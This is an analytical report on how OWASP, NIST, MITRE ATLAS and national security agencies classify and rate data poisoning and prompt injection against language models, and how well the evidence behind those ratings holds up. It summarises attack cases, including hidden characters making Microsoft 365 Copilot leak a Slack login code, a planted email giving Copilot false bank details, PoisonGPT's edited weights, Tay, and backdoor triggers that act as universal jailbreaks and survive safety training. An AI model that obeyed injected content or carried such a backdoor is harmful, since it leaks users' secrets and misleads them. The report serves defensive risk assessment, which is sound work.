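Practitioners rated prompt injection higher than its scarcity in the incident records would suggest. OWASP attributes this scarcity to a "defense effect" and concludes that the public count understates the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

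The number of incidents in a public database can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = attempts × P(success | attempt) × P(record | success).

OWASP's explanation concerns the second term. It is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, because few attempts or poor recording would produce the same count. Evidence about blocked attempts would be a better test, and companies that filter inputs to their models should have some. The explanation is also a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide, whose leads assume that attackers will fool the model whatever its developers do. Both could be true if most successful injections cause little harm, or if the defences stop most attackers but not determined ones.

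A low count could also come from the way the records describe attacks. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the guide that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds conditions that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. The centre holds the harms, which are information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation. An attack typically passes from the outside to the centre, so one attack can involve three or four of the ten risks.

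DCOD describes how attackers could put invisible characters in a shared document to get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to give away a two-factor login code for the messaging service Slack. This attack began as prompt injection and ended as information disclosure. A record written by the victim would probably emphasise the stolen code, and a classifier that assigned only one category might well file it under disclosure. The data fit this suspicion, since disclosure and misinformation, both at the centre of the diagram, did well in the records, while prompt injection, in the outer ring, did badly. The defense effect could be at work as well. Poisoning is also in the outer ring, so misfiling could reduce its count too.

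Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident records. According to Invicti, this was the widest gap in the list. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh, about what one would expect from the weights. If places were averaged, for example, a risk that came ninth in the vote and second in the records would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25.

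Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* infers that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, and so about injection, leaks and poisoning, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The claim about practitioners is reasonable, but the claim about expense goes beyond the evidence, because a count of records doesn't measure cost. In a database with a thousand wrong answers and one poisoned model, misinformation would rank far above poisoning even if the poisoned model had done more damage than all the wrong answers combined.

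OWASP handled the two disagreements between the vote and the incident records differently. It explained why the records were misleading where they ranked a risk lower than the vote did, but took them as a correction to the vote where they ranked one higher. Each judgement may be right. But if a shortage of incidents can always be explained this way, it can hardly ever count against a risk that practitioners already fear, and incident data will mostly push risks up. The published ranking doesn't settle whether OWASP would apply this reasoning in other cases. For example, the data may have contributed to output handling's fall to tenth, though Patel attributes that to the growing urgency of the other risks.

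### What the poisoning entry now covers

Help Net Security and Invicti both report that the 2026 poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion", but neither explains the term. The 2025 entry already covered poisoned fine-tuning data, so the addition may concern the process more than the data. For example, a customer might use a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The customer would supply the data openly and with permission, unlike an attacker who secretly alters someone else's dataset.

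The entry has therefore broadened again, as it did in 2025, so its fourth place that year and fifth place in 2026 are not quite comparable.

The new scope would cover alignment data. Instruction examples and preference comparisons are both used in fine-tuning, broadly defined, and the 2026 definition that Vectra AI quotes refers simply to "data or model artifacts". However, the published accounts don't mention preference comparisons or human feedback among the additions.

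The guide's main advice has also shifted from the model to the system around it. Its leads tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. This helps against some poisoned models. If a backdoor makes an assistant try to delete a company's files, narrow permissions will block the deletion, just as they would if a prompt injection had caused it.

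They would help much less in the case of the invented Quillnet library, where the assistant only suggests an unsafe line of code, which takes no special permission, and a programmer accepts it. The advice that Citadelo reports under misinformation is more useful there. It recommends separating the generation of an answer from acting on it, and checking the claims in between. This check works whether the unsafe line came from an attacker's web page or an ordinary mistake, so a developer can justify it without knowing how common poisoning is.

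OWASP also replaced the 2025 edition's links to other frameworks in each entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI. It does not include NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy.

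## How does NIST classify poisoning, and does it say how likely it is?

NIST does not rank attacks on AI systems or estimate how often they happen. In the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into several kinds according to what the attacker controls and wants to achieve. They write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world", but other passages make them sound much easier.

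### Five properties of an attack

The taxonomy sorts attacks by five properties. The table applies them to the fictional Quillnet attack, in which someone bought a lapsed tutorial site so that coding assistants would recommend an unsafe setting.

| Property | Main options | The Quillnet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive (sorts or scores things, like a spam filter) or generative (produces text, images or other content) | Generative |
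| Stage of learning | Training or deployment | Training |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt the service (availability), make it misbehave (integrity), extract confidential information (privacy) or, for generative systems, get round restrictions on use (misuse) | Integrity |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, the model, source code or documents read at run time; ability to send queries | Control of some training data |
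| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box), or little or none (black-box) | Little or none |

The last two properties bear somewhat on likelihood, because more people can carry out an attack that needs little access or knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical for roughly this reason. By contrast, the early attacks on worm-signature software and spam filters assumed that the attacker knew the training algorithm and the data. But two attacks could match on all five properties even if one were common and the other had never been tried.

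### The kinds of poisoning

| Kind | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | It makes the model worse at everything | Spam padded with ordinary words teaches a filter to block legitimate mail |
| Targeted poisoning | It changes the output for a few chosen inputs | A few samples with a false label teach a classifier to misjudge one particular item |
| Backdoor poisoning | It changes the output when a trigger is present | Training images with a small patch and a false label make a classifier misread any image with that patch |
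| Clean-label poisoning | The attacker supplies examples but cannot choose their labels | An attacker submits files to a malware-sharing platform, where antivirus software labels them |
| Model poisoning | The attacker changes the model directly | One of many computers jointly training a model sends in a harmful update |

These kinds of poisoning overlap. Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning differ in their effects, while "clean-label" describes a limit on the attacker, so the taxonomy also has an entry for clean-label backdoors. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one under each of availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how concerned NIST is about poisoning.

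Most of the categories come from research on classifiers, and some don't fit language models well. In pretraining, the next token is the label, so whoever writes a web page also supplies the labels. Preference comparisons are closer to the clean-label case, since an attacker might write one of the answers while someone else judges which is better.

The distinction between targeted and backdoor poisoning is also less clear for language models. In the predictive part of the taxonomy, a backdoor attacker needs to control some inputs after deployment to insert the trigger. With a language model, the trigger could be a company's name, which ordinary users will type anyway. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a model that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a particular word, which is a backdoor under the definition used here.

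### Poisoning in the part on generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues discuss the poisoning of generative models in their section on supply chain attacks. Developers collect training data from many outside sources and often build on models that others have trained, so an attacker can tamper with either before it reaches them. However, the index at the front of the document lists only model poisoning under supply chain attacks and puts data poisoning under availability and integrity, so a security team using the index to find supply chain risks could miss data poisoning. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on the first page of the index, but the supply chain entry for generative AI is on the second page.

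The section covers alignment data, which OWASP's 2023 and 2025 entries left partly implicit. It states that poisoning can affect instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it describes one possible result, a backdoor phrase that acts as a "universal jailbreak" by letting anyone who types it get answers to requests the model would normally refuse. But alignment data has no category or identifier of its own, and the section doesn't say whether it is easier or harder to poison than web text.

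The passage on data poisoning cites only research, not incidents. The research includes the experiment on web-scale datasets and studies of poisoned instructions, poisoned feedback and insecure code suggestions.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning from "fine-tuning circumvention", the removal of a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. If OWASP means the same thing by "fine-tuning subversion" in its 2026 poisoning entry, a count of incidents under that entry would not be a count of poisoning as NIST defines it.

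### What changed from the 2024 edition

In the previous edition, published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues also put the poisoning of generative models under supply chain attacks. That category had a separate heading for deserialization vulnerabilities, which let a file run hidden code when a computer loads it. The 2025 edition dropped that heading and divided poisoning into data poisoning and model poisoning. By contrast, OWASP had added malicious pickle files, which exploit deserialization flaws, to its own poisoning entry four months earlier.

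The 2025 edition also added the numbered index and a section on poisoning in the real world, and it describes its purpose a little differently. The 2024 edition called the five properties dimensions of "risk assessment". Likelihood is half of what such an assessment needs, but that edition said "Quantifying these likelihoods is beyond the scope of this document." The 2025 edition still doesn't quantify likelihood, though its executive summary contains neither phrase. Near the end, Vassilev and colleagues write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI in light of the attacks and the available defences.

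### Is poisoning easy or difficult?

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy "to inform other standards and future practice guides". They chose attacks that were widely studied and currently effective, so an attack's inclusion shows that researchers have studied it and that it can succeed, but not that criminals use it.

NIST explains its remark about difficulty by saying that poisoning requires control over the training process. That seems too strong for data poisoning, which requires control over only some of the data. Elsewhere, NIST writes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training, and that attacks on generative models "may be practical" because a small share of poisoned data can be enough. When NIST announced the 2024 edition, co-author Alina Oprea said that most of the attacks it covered were "fairly easy to mount", and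 that an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples.

These statements are mostly compatible because they concern different steps of an attack. Oprea's is about what happens once the attacker controls the samples, which is P(effect | collection) in the product given earlier. The remark about difficulty is about getting that control, which is P(collection | attempt). Neither statement covers how likely an attacker is to try, which is P(attempt).

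The section on real-world poisoning describes three cases, all of which predate today's chatbots or concern other kinds of system. One is Tay. In another, attackers sent millions of emails at about the same time to corrupt the training of Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. In the third, somebody submitted slightly varied samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which caused it to misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that all three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the other two cases are limited as evidence in the same way as Tay.

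A few passages do suggest that the threat is growing. Vassilev and colleagues write that publicly available poisoning tools, designed to help artists protect their work, increase the risk of large-scale attacks on image data. They also write that the sophistication and impacts of attacks on machine learning have been "increasing steadily". The 2024 edition used "potential impact" rather than "impacts". They give no figures for either trend, and the second covers attacks of every kind, not only poisoning.

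The number of pages NIST gives an attack doesn't indicate its importance either. The part on generative AI has about two pages on supply chain attacks and about eleven on the two forms of prompt attack, but the part on predictive AI has more than eight on poisoning alone. These page counts probably reflect how much research there was to summarise.

### The 2020 interviews

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning has "gained more attention in industry applications", and cite Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Poisoning came first in that study's poll, and a reader who follows the reference could easily take the result for a ranking that NIST endorses, but Vassilev and colleagues don't call poisoning industry's leading concern.

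Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" Each respondent could pick only one.

| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
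| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Poisoning's lead over model stealing is also small. If each of the 16 respondents who chose one or the other had tossed a coin, poisoning would have got ten or more votes about 23% of the time.

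A larger problem is that the question was about impact, not likelihood. A bank could sensibly answer "poisoning" because a poisoned model would ruin it, even if it thought the attack very unlikely. Siva Kumar and colleagues themselves write that risk depends on both, and suggest that organisations assess likelihood through authorised attacks on their own systems.

The options overlapped as well. "Backdoored ML" got four answers and "attacking the ML supply chain" got none, although both were listed with the same paper as their example. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many respondents were probably choosing among unfamiliar terms. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that many respondents chose poisoning partly because of Tay's fame, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay in its answer. To that extent, the poll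 and NIST's list of real cases both rest on Tay and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The sample left out startups, and most of the organisations operated from the United States or Europe. Ten were cybersecurity organisations. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a later user study, partly inspired by these interviews, to test whether concern about such attacks depends on a person's background in security, machine learning or privacy. If concern does depend on background, a sample with fewer security firms might have produced a different ranking.

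Finally, the interviews came out in February 2020, more than two and a half years before ChatGPT. The respondents were thinking about systems such as product recommenders, and prompt injection wasn't among the options. The study reasonably supports NIST's modest claim that industry had begun to notice poisoning, but not a claim that companies fear poisoning more than any other attack on language models.

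### The defences and their limits

Availability poisoning is usually the easiest kind to notice, because the model does worse on ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues describe several ways to prevent it, including leaving out any training sample that lowers the model's accuracy. That method would do little against the Quillnet page, since a wrong line about an obscure library wouldn't lower the score on a general test. Checking trillions of tokens this way would also take an impractical amount of computation.

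NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that, for one form of it, no general defence is possible. Researchers have done far more work on defences against backdoors. Some methods search the training data for outliers, while others try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model. Most were made for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and subtler triggers can evade them.

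One of the papers they cite shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, if ten pages link a phrase to an odd piece of code, the model learns the same association whether an attacker or ten careless programmers wrote them.

Some defences do come with a guarantee. For example, a developer can split the training records into 100 groups, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Each record that an attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. If n₁ classifiers vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the attacker must change at least

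(n₁ − n₂) / 2

votes to produce a tie. With 70 votes against 30, that is 20, so 19 poisoned records can't change the result, whatever they contain. But each classifier has learned from only 1% of the data. A language model trained on so little would be much weaker, and it isn't obvious how a hundred of them should vote on an essay. Vassilev and colleagues list the extension of such methods to very large models as an unsolved problem.

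For generative models, NIST recommends filtering the data as well as checking hashes, but warns that finding poisoned records in a large collection may be very difficult. It also suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do, much as OWASP's project leads now advise. Later training is not a dependable remedy, because backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training in research that NIST cites.

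NIST describes the design of defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Researchers test defences under different assumptions, so their results are often not comparable, and many defences look strong until somebody devises an attack against them. Unreliable defences add to the risk because a successful attack would be hard to detect or undo. They may also make poisoning more attractive to people who already want to do harm, but they don't otherwise make an attempt more likely.

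### Do NIST's other documents set priorities?

Vassilev and colleagues suggest that readers who want help assessing risk use NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). Its suggested actions mainly address governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, the four topics to which the public working group NIST drew on limited itself. These actions could help with poisoning, and wider disclosure might eventually provide the records needed to estimate its likelihood. But an organisation could improve in all four areas without deciding whether poisoning matters more than prompt injection.

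NIST suggests priorities in SP 800-218A, its guide to secure software development for generative AI. According to slides from the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry body that writes printing standards, each task in the guide has a suggested priority that organisations can use as a starting point for their own. These priorities rank tasks, and one task may guard against several dangers. For example, controlling who can change a training dataset helps against poisoning, accidental damage and theft, so a high priority for that task wouldn't show how NIST ranks the three dangers.

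Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. According to the National Law Review, organisations should include data poisoning in their risk assessments, alongside attacks such as model evasion, and should standardise how they calculate and prioritise AI risks. An organisation that follows this advice has to consider poisoning, but must find its own figures for likelihood and severity. The profile was still in development in May 2026, when NIST held a working session on its contents (*Cyber AI Profile Working Session Profile Elements Slides*, 2026).

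NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The annotated outline NIST (2026) issued for a January workshop covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI. It may suit a company that trains a fraud detector on its own records, but it was not written for a developer deciding how much to spend on protecting a language model's pretraining text.

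## What does MITRE ATLAS mean by calling poisoning "Realized"?

In MITRE ATLAS, "Realized" means that a threat actor has used a technique in a real incident. Training Data Poisoning has this label, but a single incident, such as the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, would be enough to justify it. The label alone is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a modern language model, and even weaker evidence that anyone has poisoned alignment data.

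### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, lists 16 tactics, such as Initial Access (getting into a system) and Persistence (keeping access to it). It also lists techniques, some of which have sub-techniques, and mitigations, which are defences such as recording a dataset's source and every change to it. Its case studies divide attacks into steps and link each step to a technique and a tactic.

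The Tay case study, for example, has four steps. Users reached the chatbot through Twitter messages (AI Model Access). They exploited Tay's use of its conversations as training data (Initial Access) and skewed that data towards racist and offensive language (Persistence). Tay then repeated such language to other people (Impact). MITRE links the Persistence step to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). Poisoning fits Persistence because a model can keep the behaviour after the poisoned data is gone.

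The identifiers don't indicate importance. In July 2026 MITRE added advice on red teams, the groups that organisations authorise to attack their own systems. MITRE advises these teams to use ATLAS to find relevant attacks and then prioritise them by likelihood and severity. ATLAS supplies neither figure, so each team must estimate both.

The maturity label is the closest thing ATLAS has to a grade. It dates from September 2025, when the catalogue held 66 techniques and 33 case studies. ATLAS defines maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". The lowest level, Feasible, means the technique has worked in "a research or academic setting". The next, Demonstrated, means it has worked in "a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system". The highest, Realized, means it has been used "by a threat actor".

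Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists a filter based on these labels among his project's additions to ATLAS. The Center recommends using the filter to set priorities, but this works badly for poisoning. ATLAS labels Training Data Poisoning as Realized and indirect prompt injection as only Demonstrated, so a security team that sorted its work by label would deal with poisoned training data first, although prompt injection has topped every edition of OWASP's list.

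### The labels on poisoning techniques

The table lists the labels in the July 2026 data file and includes indirect prompt injection for comparison. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a document store before it answers.

| Technique in ATLAS | What it covers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| **Training Data Poisoning** (AML.T0020) | Training-data poisoning at any stage | Realized |
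| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Poisoned data from a supplier, or malware in a dataset | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Offering a poisoned dataset to others | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) | Offering a tampered model, or one with malware | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Changing a model's weights, directly or by training | Demonstrated |
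| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | Malware in a model file | Realized |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Retrieval poisoning | Demonstrated |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Activating a backdoor | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Prompt injection through outside content | Demonstrated |

OWASP's 2026 guide maps its risks to ATLAS, but its poisoning entry is so broad that no single label here would fit it.

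A label reflects the best evidence for any use of the technique. If a technique T has variants v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, then in effect

label(T) = the highest of label(v₁), label(v₂), …, label(vₖ).

For example, ATLAS rates the technique Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts as Realized overall. It gives the same rating to the sub-techniques for models and for agent tools, but rates the one for datasets only Demonstrated. A reader who saw only the overall rating would not know that the evidence on datasets was weaker.

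Training Data Poisoning has no sub-techniques, so one label covers the poisoning of malware detectors, chatbots that learn from live messages, pretraining text and preference comparisons. If MITRE divided the technique by stage of training, some of the sub-techniques might well be only Demonstrated or Feasible. The label also doesn't distinguish an attack that worked once in 2016 from one that criminals use every day.

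MITRE labels Training Data Poisoning as Realized and Poison AI Model as Demonstrated, even though it counts "training the model on poisoned data" as a way to carry out Poison AI Model. If Tay trained on poisoned data, both should be Realized. The most likely explanation is that Poison AI Model is for attackers who run the training themselves, while Training Data Poisoning is for those who only supply or alter data, but the definitions don't make this clear.

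The labels are also misleading when read together, because high labels on every step of an attack don't show that anyone has carried out all the steps in a single attack. An attack through a public dataset would involve publishing the dataset (Demonstrated), getting a developer to take it in (Realized), changing the model through training (Realized) and making the model less reliable (Realized). MITRE links the last three techniques to Tay, a case in which nobody published a dataset.

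Retrieval poisoning is a simpler case because a clear example supports its label. Researchers at the security company Zenity found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant indexed every email in an inbox, including unopened ones. They sent a user an email with false bank details for a supplier, written so that Copilot would find it when the user asked for those details. The attack involved no training, and Copilot could then direct a payment to the wrong account.

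### Tay

MITRE dates the attack on Tay to 23 March 2016 and attributes it to users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, who had coordinated their abusive messages. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot, then apologised and published the lessons it had learned.

There is some doubt about how much of this Tay learned. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which made it repeat whatever a user typed. An insult posted this way would not be evidence of learning, because a program that never learned anything would have posted it too. By the definitions used here, using the function this way would be closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

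According to MITRE, users poisoned Tay by using the command to make it repeat offensive phrases, which skewed the data it learned from. The best evidence for this is that Tay later used such language, unprompted, with innocent users, which can't be explained by Tay merely repeating users' phrases on command. However, MITRE doesn't say in the case study how many of Tay's offensive posts were unprompted, and only those posts help show whether Tay learned from the phrases it was made to repeat.

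It also doesn't explain how Tay stored what it learned. Training may have changed the model's weights. But if Tay kept a list of users' phrases and picked replies from it, the attack was more like retrieval poisoning, and Microsoft could have undone it by deleting the phrases. Tay probably did learn something from the abuse, but it is unclear how much or how.

Even if all of Tay's offensive output came from learning, the attackers had an unusually easy task because Tay took its users' messages as training data. In the product of probabilities given at the start, P(collection | attempt) was therefore close to 1. A planted web page works only if a crawler fetches it, the developer's filters keep it, and its effect survives later training.

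### VirusTotal

The other old incident involves no language model. MITRE calls it "VirusTotal Poisoning", dates it to 2020 and lists the attacker as unknown.

Threat researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. The samples looked equivalent when compared by their text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also had the same compile time, the moment when source code is turned into a program, which would be unlikely if the files had been built separately.

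The researchers concluded that somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce mutants of the original file. Some of the mutants would not run, but they were still classified as the same ransomware.

These findings show that someone flooded the platform with variants and that broken files received a ransomware label. NIST's taxonomy describes the outcome as misclassification, which is fair if a file that can't run doesn't count as ransomware. But the findings alone don't show that a detector was trained on the variants and then did worse on other files, which a successful poisoning attack would require.

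The motive is also uncertain. The sender may have wanted to corrupt the data that detectors learn from, but a criminal testing which mutants could evade existing antivirus software might have submitted much the same files. The case is reasonable evidence that outsiders can put large amounts of misleading material into a shared source of security data, but weaker evidence that anyone has profited from doing so.

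### Two cases in which nobody planted any poison

MITRE also links Training Data Poisoning to an exercise in split-view poisoning, the attack through expired domains. Researchers bought such domains and counted the incoming requests to show that people were still downloading the dataset. They did not put any poisoned records on the domains.

The exercise shows convincingly that a stranger could have supplied data to those people. In terms of the earlier product, this is evidence about collection. The poisoning step is hypothetical, since MITRE describes it only as something an adversary "could" do. MITRE also links this exercise to the publishing of poisoned datasets. If it labeled that technique Demonstrated because of this exercise, the label slightly overstates the evidence.

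The case study on container registries (AML.CS0028) also mixes real and hypothetical steps, and it concerns models rather than training data. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and a registry stores containers for computers to fetch. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private registries open to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders write to them as well as read from them.

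The researchers downloaded several terabytes of data, with over 20,000 container images. Inside were 1,453 different AI models for tasks such as recognising faces, identity documents and objects, and some for processing language. Up to this point, MITRE describes what the researchers did. The remaining steps describe what an adversary could do:

1. Alter a model's weights or structure.
2. Upload the altered package under the original's name and tag.
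3. Wait for the victim's automated systems to fetch it.
4. Benefit when the model misclassifies something.

The researchers took files from registries that belonged to real organisations, but the case study describes no altered model and no victim who ran one. MITRE labels the container-registry technique Demonstrated, so it evidently doesn't count the case as an incident involving a threat actor. The case study also doesn't cite Training Data Poisoning, and overwriting one of these models would be model poisoning.

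MITRE's labels "incident" and "exercise" are not always a good guide to what happened, so it is safer to check who acted and what they changed. In a 2020 case that MITRE calls an incident, an outside researcher got into a code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and found credentials and access to 70,000 video samples. Someone with that access could have poisoned the training data, but the researcher isn't said to have done so. In a case that MITRE calls an exercise, a man extracted a secret key from MathGPT, a public application for solving mathematical problems, and made the live service hang.

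### Does the label apply to alignment data?

MITRE's current definition of Training Data Poisoning covers alignment data. It includes fine-tuning data and the manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes". OWASP's 2025 entry is less explicit and doesn't mention human feedback.

This definition is also broader than an older one, which MITRE D3FEND lists as Poison Training Data. The older definition says that an attacker modifies data or labels to embed a vulnerability, which a trigger activates later. It doesn't mention fine-tuning or feedback. It fits a backdoor in an image classifier well but fits Tay poorly, because Tay needed no trigger to be offensive.

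ATLAS's description of poisoning now includes fine-tuning and feedback, but rewriting the description didn't add evidence that attackers have poisoned either. A reader could easily conclude from the "Realized" label that they have poisoned both, though the Tay incident would justify the label even if they had poisoned neither.

The messages users sent Tay were more like web text that arrived live than like preference comparisons. They could be called feedback, and MITRE does say that the attackers exploited a "feedback loop", but feedback in alignment usually means judgements of a model's answers. Tay's users supplied the offensive text itself, and the case study doesn't describe anyone rating replies or a reward model learning from ratings.

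Tay is more relevant to a developer who trains a chatbot on its users' conversations or ratings. Such a developer should expect some users to coordinate an attack. But the developer could collect the data for months, filter it and test the new model before release, whereas Tay's users saw results within a day. The incident is a reason to take attempts seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they would succeed.

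Some ATLAS case studies involve tampering with the weights of more recent language models. In the PoisonGPT exercise, researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an openly available model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's. The two models' accuracy on a test of toxic language differed by only 0.1%, so a user who ran that test would probably not have noticed the change. The exercise is useful evidence that a tampered language model can look normal, but the researchers changed the weights directly and poisoned no training data. The malicious models that criminals place on public repositories are not examples of training-data poisoning either.

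A shortage of suitable cases doesn't show that alignment data is safe. ATLAS accepts proposals from companies and researchers, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense says its project made case studies easier to submit. By Vectra AI's count, the number of case studies rose from 33 in September 2025 to 68 by July 2026, which may partly reflect easier submission rather than more attacks. A security firm gains publicity from reporting a clever exercise, but a developer who found that a contractor had been planting bad preference comparisons would have much less reason to tell anyone.

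## What do national cybersecurity agencies tell organisations about poisoning?

National cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to record where their training data came from, check that nobody has altered it and filter out anything suspicious. In the documents compared below, they do not rank poisoning against other threats, and they disagree about whether it is happening. Eight agencies wrote in March 2026 that attackers were already poisoning training data, but the document they apparently relied on describes no specific case. A month earlier, the French agency had written that it knew of no such incident involving generative AI. The French statement is more precise, although poisoning leaves so little trace that an agency could easily fail to hear of an attack.

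### The joint guidance of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, six agencies published joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems learn from and use. They were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of those organisations use models that somebody else trained, so they can't follow some of the advice themselves.

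The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), covers three areas of risk:

- **Data supply chain:** data or models obtained from others may be inaccurate or poisoned.
- **Maliciously modified data:** someone changes data to make a system unreliable or harmful.
- **Data drift:** the inputs to a working system gradually stop resembling its training data, usually with no attacker involved.

The agencies discuss poisoning under both the supply chain and modified data. The part on "maliciously modified" data also covers missing metadata, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates, all of which can happen without an attacker, so its length is a poor measure of how worried the agencies are about poisoning.

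The supply chain part covers split-view and frontrunning poisoning, then datasets crawled from the open web. The agencies consider crawled data even riskier, because no trusted curator looks for malicious edits and there is no original copy to compare a page with. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until there is some way to establish trust in it.

That advice is hard to follow for anyone training a language model, because the agencies also admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data on this scale. They call it "a best-effort endeavor". Most organisations will have to rely on the company that built their model. The agencies suggest asking that company to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, but a company could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for poison. The agencies also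 suggest that suppliers provide test results for their filters, which would be more informative.

The guidance also includes a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from drift. If a system's behaviour changes slowly, drift is the more likely cause, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. This could work for a system that keeps learning, as Tay did. It would help much less with a model trained once on a fixed collection of text, because the poisoned behaviour is present from release, leaving no change to detect. The coding assistant in the Quillnet example would have recommended the unsafe setting from the start.

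### The evidence behind it

The agencies list 34 works. Half are NIST standards and reports, many of them on encryption, storage or general risk management. The table shows the works they cite on poisoning or tracing data.

| Work cited | What it supports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' 2023 study of web-scale datasets | Every figure on the cost and reach of poisoning | Demonstration |
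| A review of research on foundation models, NIST's taxonomy and a US Department of Homeland Security study | The general statement that attackers try to deceive or disrupt AI systems | Reviews and expert analysis |
| Two pages of OWASP's AI Exchange | Diluting poisoned data; choosing suppliers who guard against poisoning | Expert opinion |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | The term "disinformation" for false information planted in training data | Terminology |
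| A 2021 report from the European standards body ETSI and the joint guidelines of 2023 | Tracking where data came from | Earlier guidance |

The list contains one experimental study of poisoning but no incidents, and leaves out even Microsoft's Tay chatbot. The agencies say an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. They add that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before a snapshot.

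These figures concern P(collection | attempt), the probability in the product given at the start that an attempt gets data into a collection. The low prices make an attempt somewhat more plausible, since almost anyone could afford one, but they don't show how many people want to make one. LAION-2B and COYO-700M, the two datasets the agencies name as vulnerable to bought domains, pair images with captions, so the Wikipedia figure is more relevant to language models.

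The agencies call both methods "viable threats", a fair description of attacks that are cheap and that researchers have shown to be possible. They also write that "Malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", which suggests that real attacks happen, but in context the sentence reads as an explanation of what poisoning is. The agencies name no victim, date or system, and in that paragraph they cite only the three general works in the table. They used the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy. Two months before the agencies published their guidance, NIST had replaced that edition with one that added real-world cases.

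### What would the controls catch?

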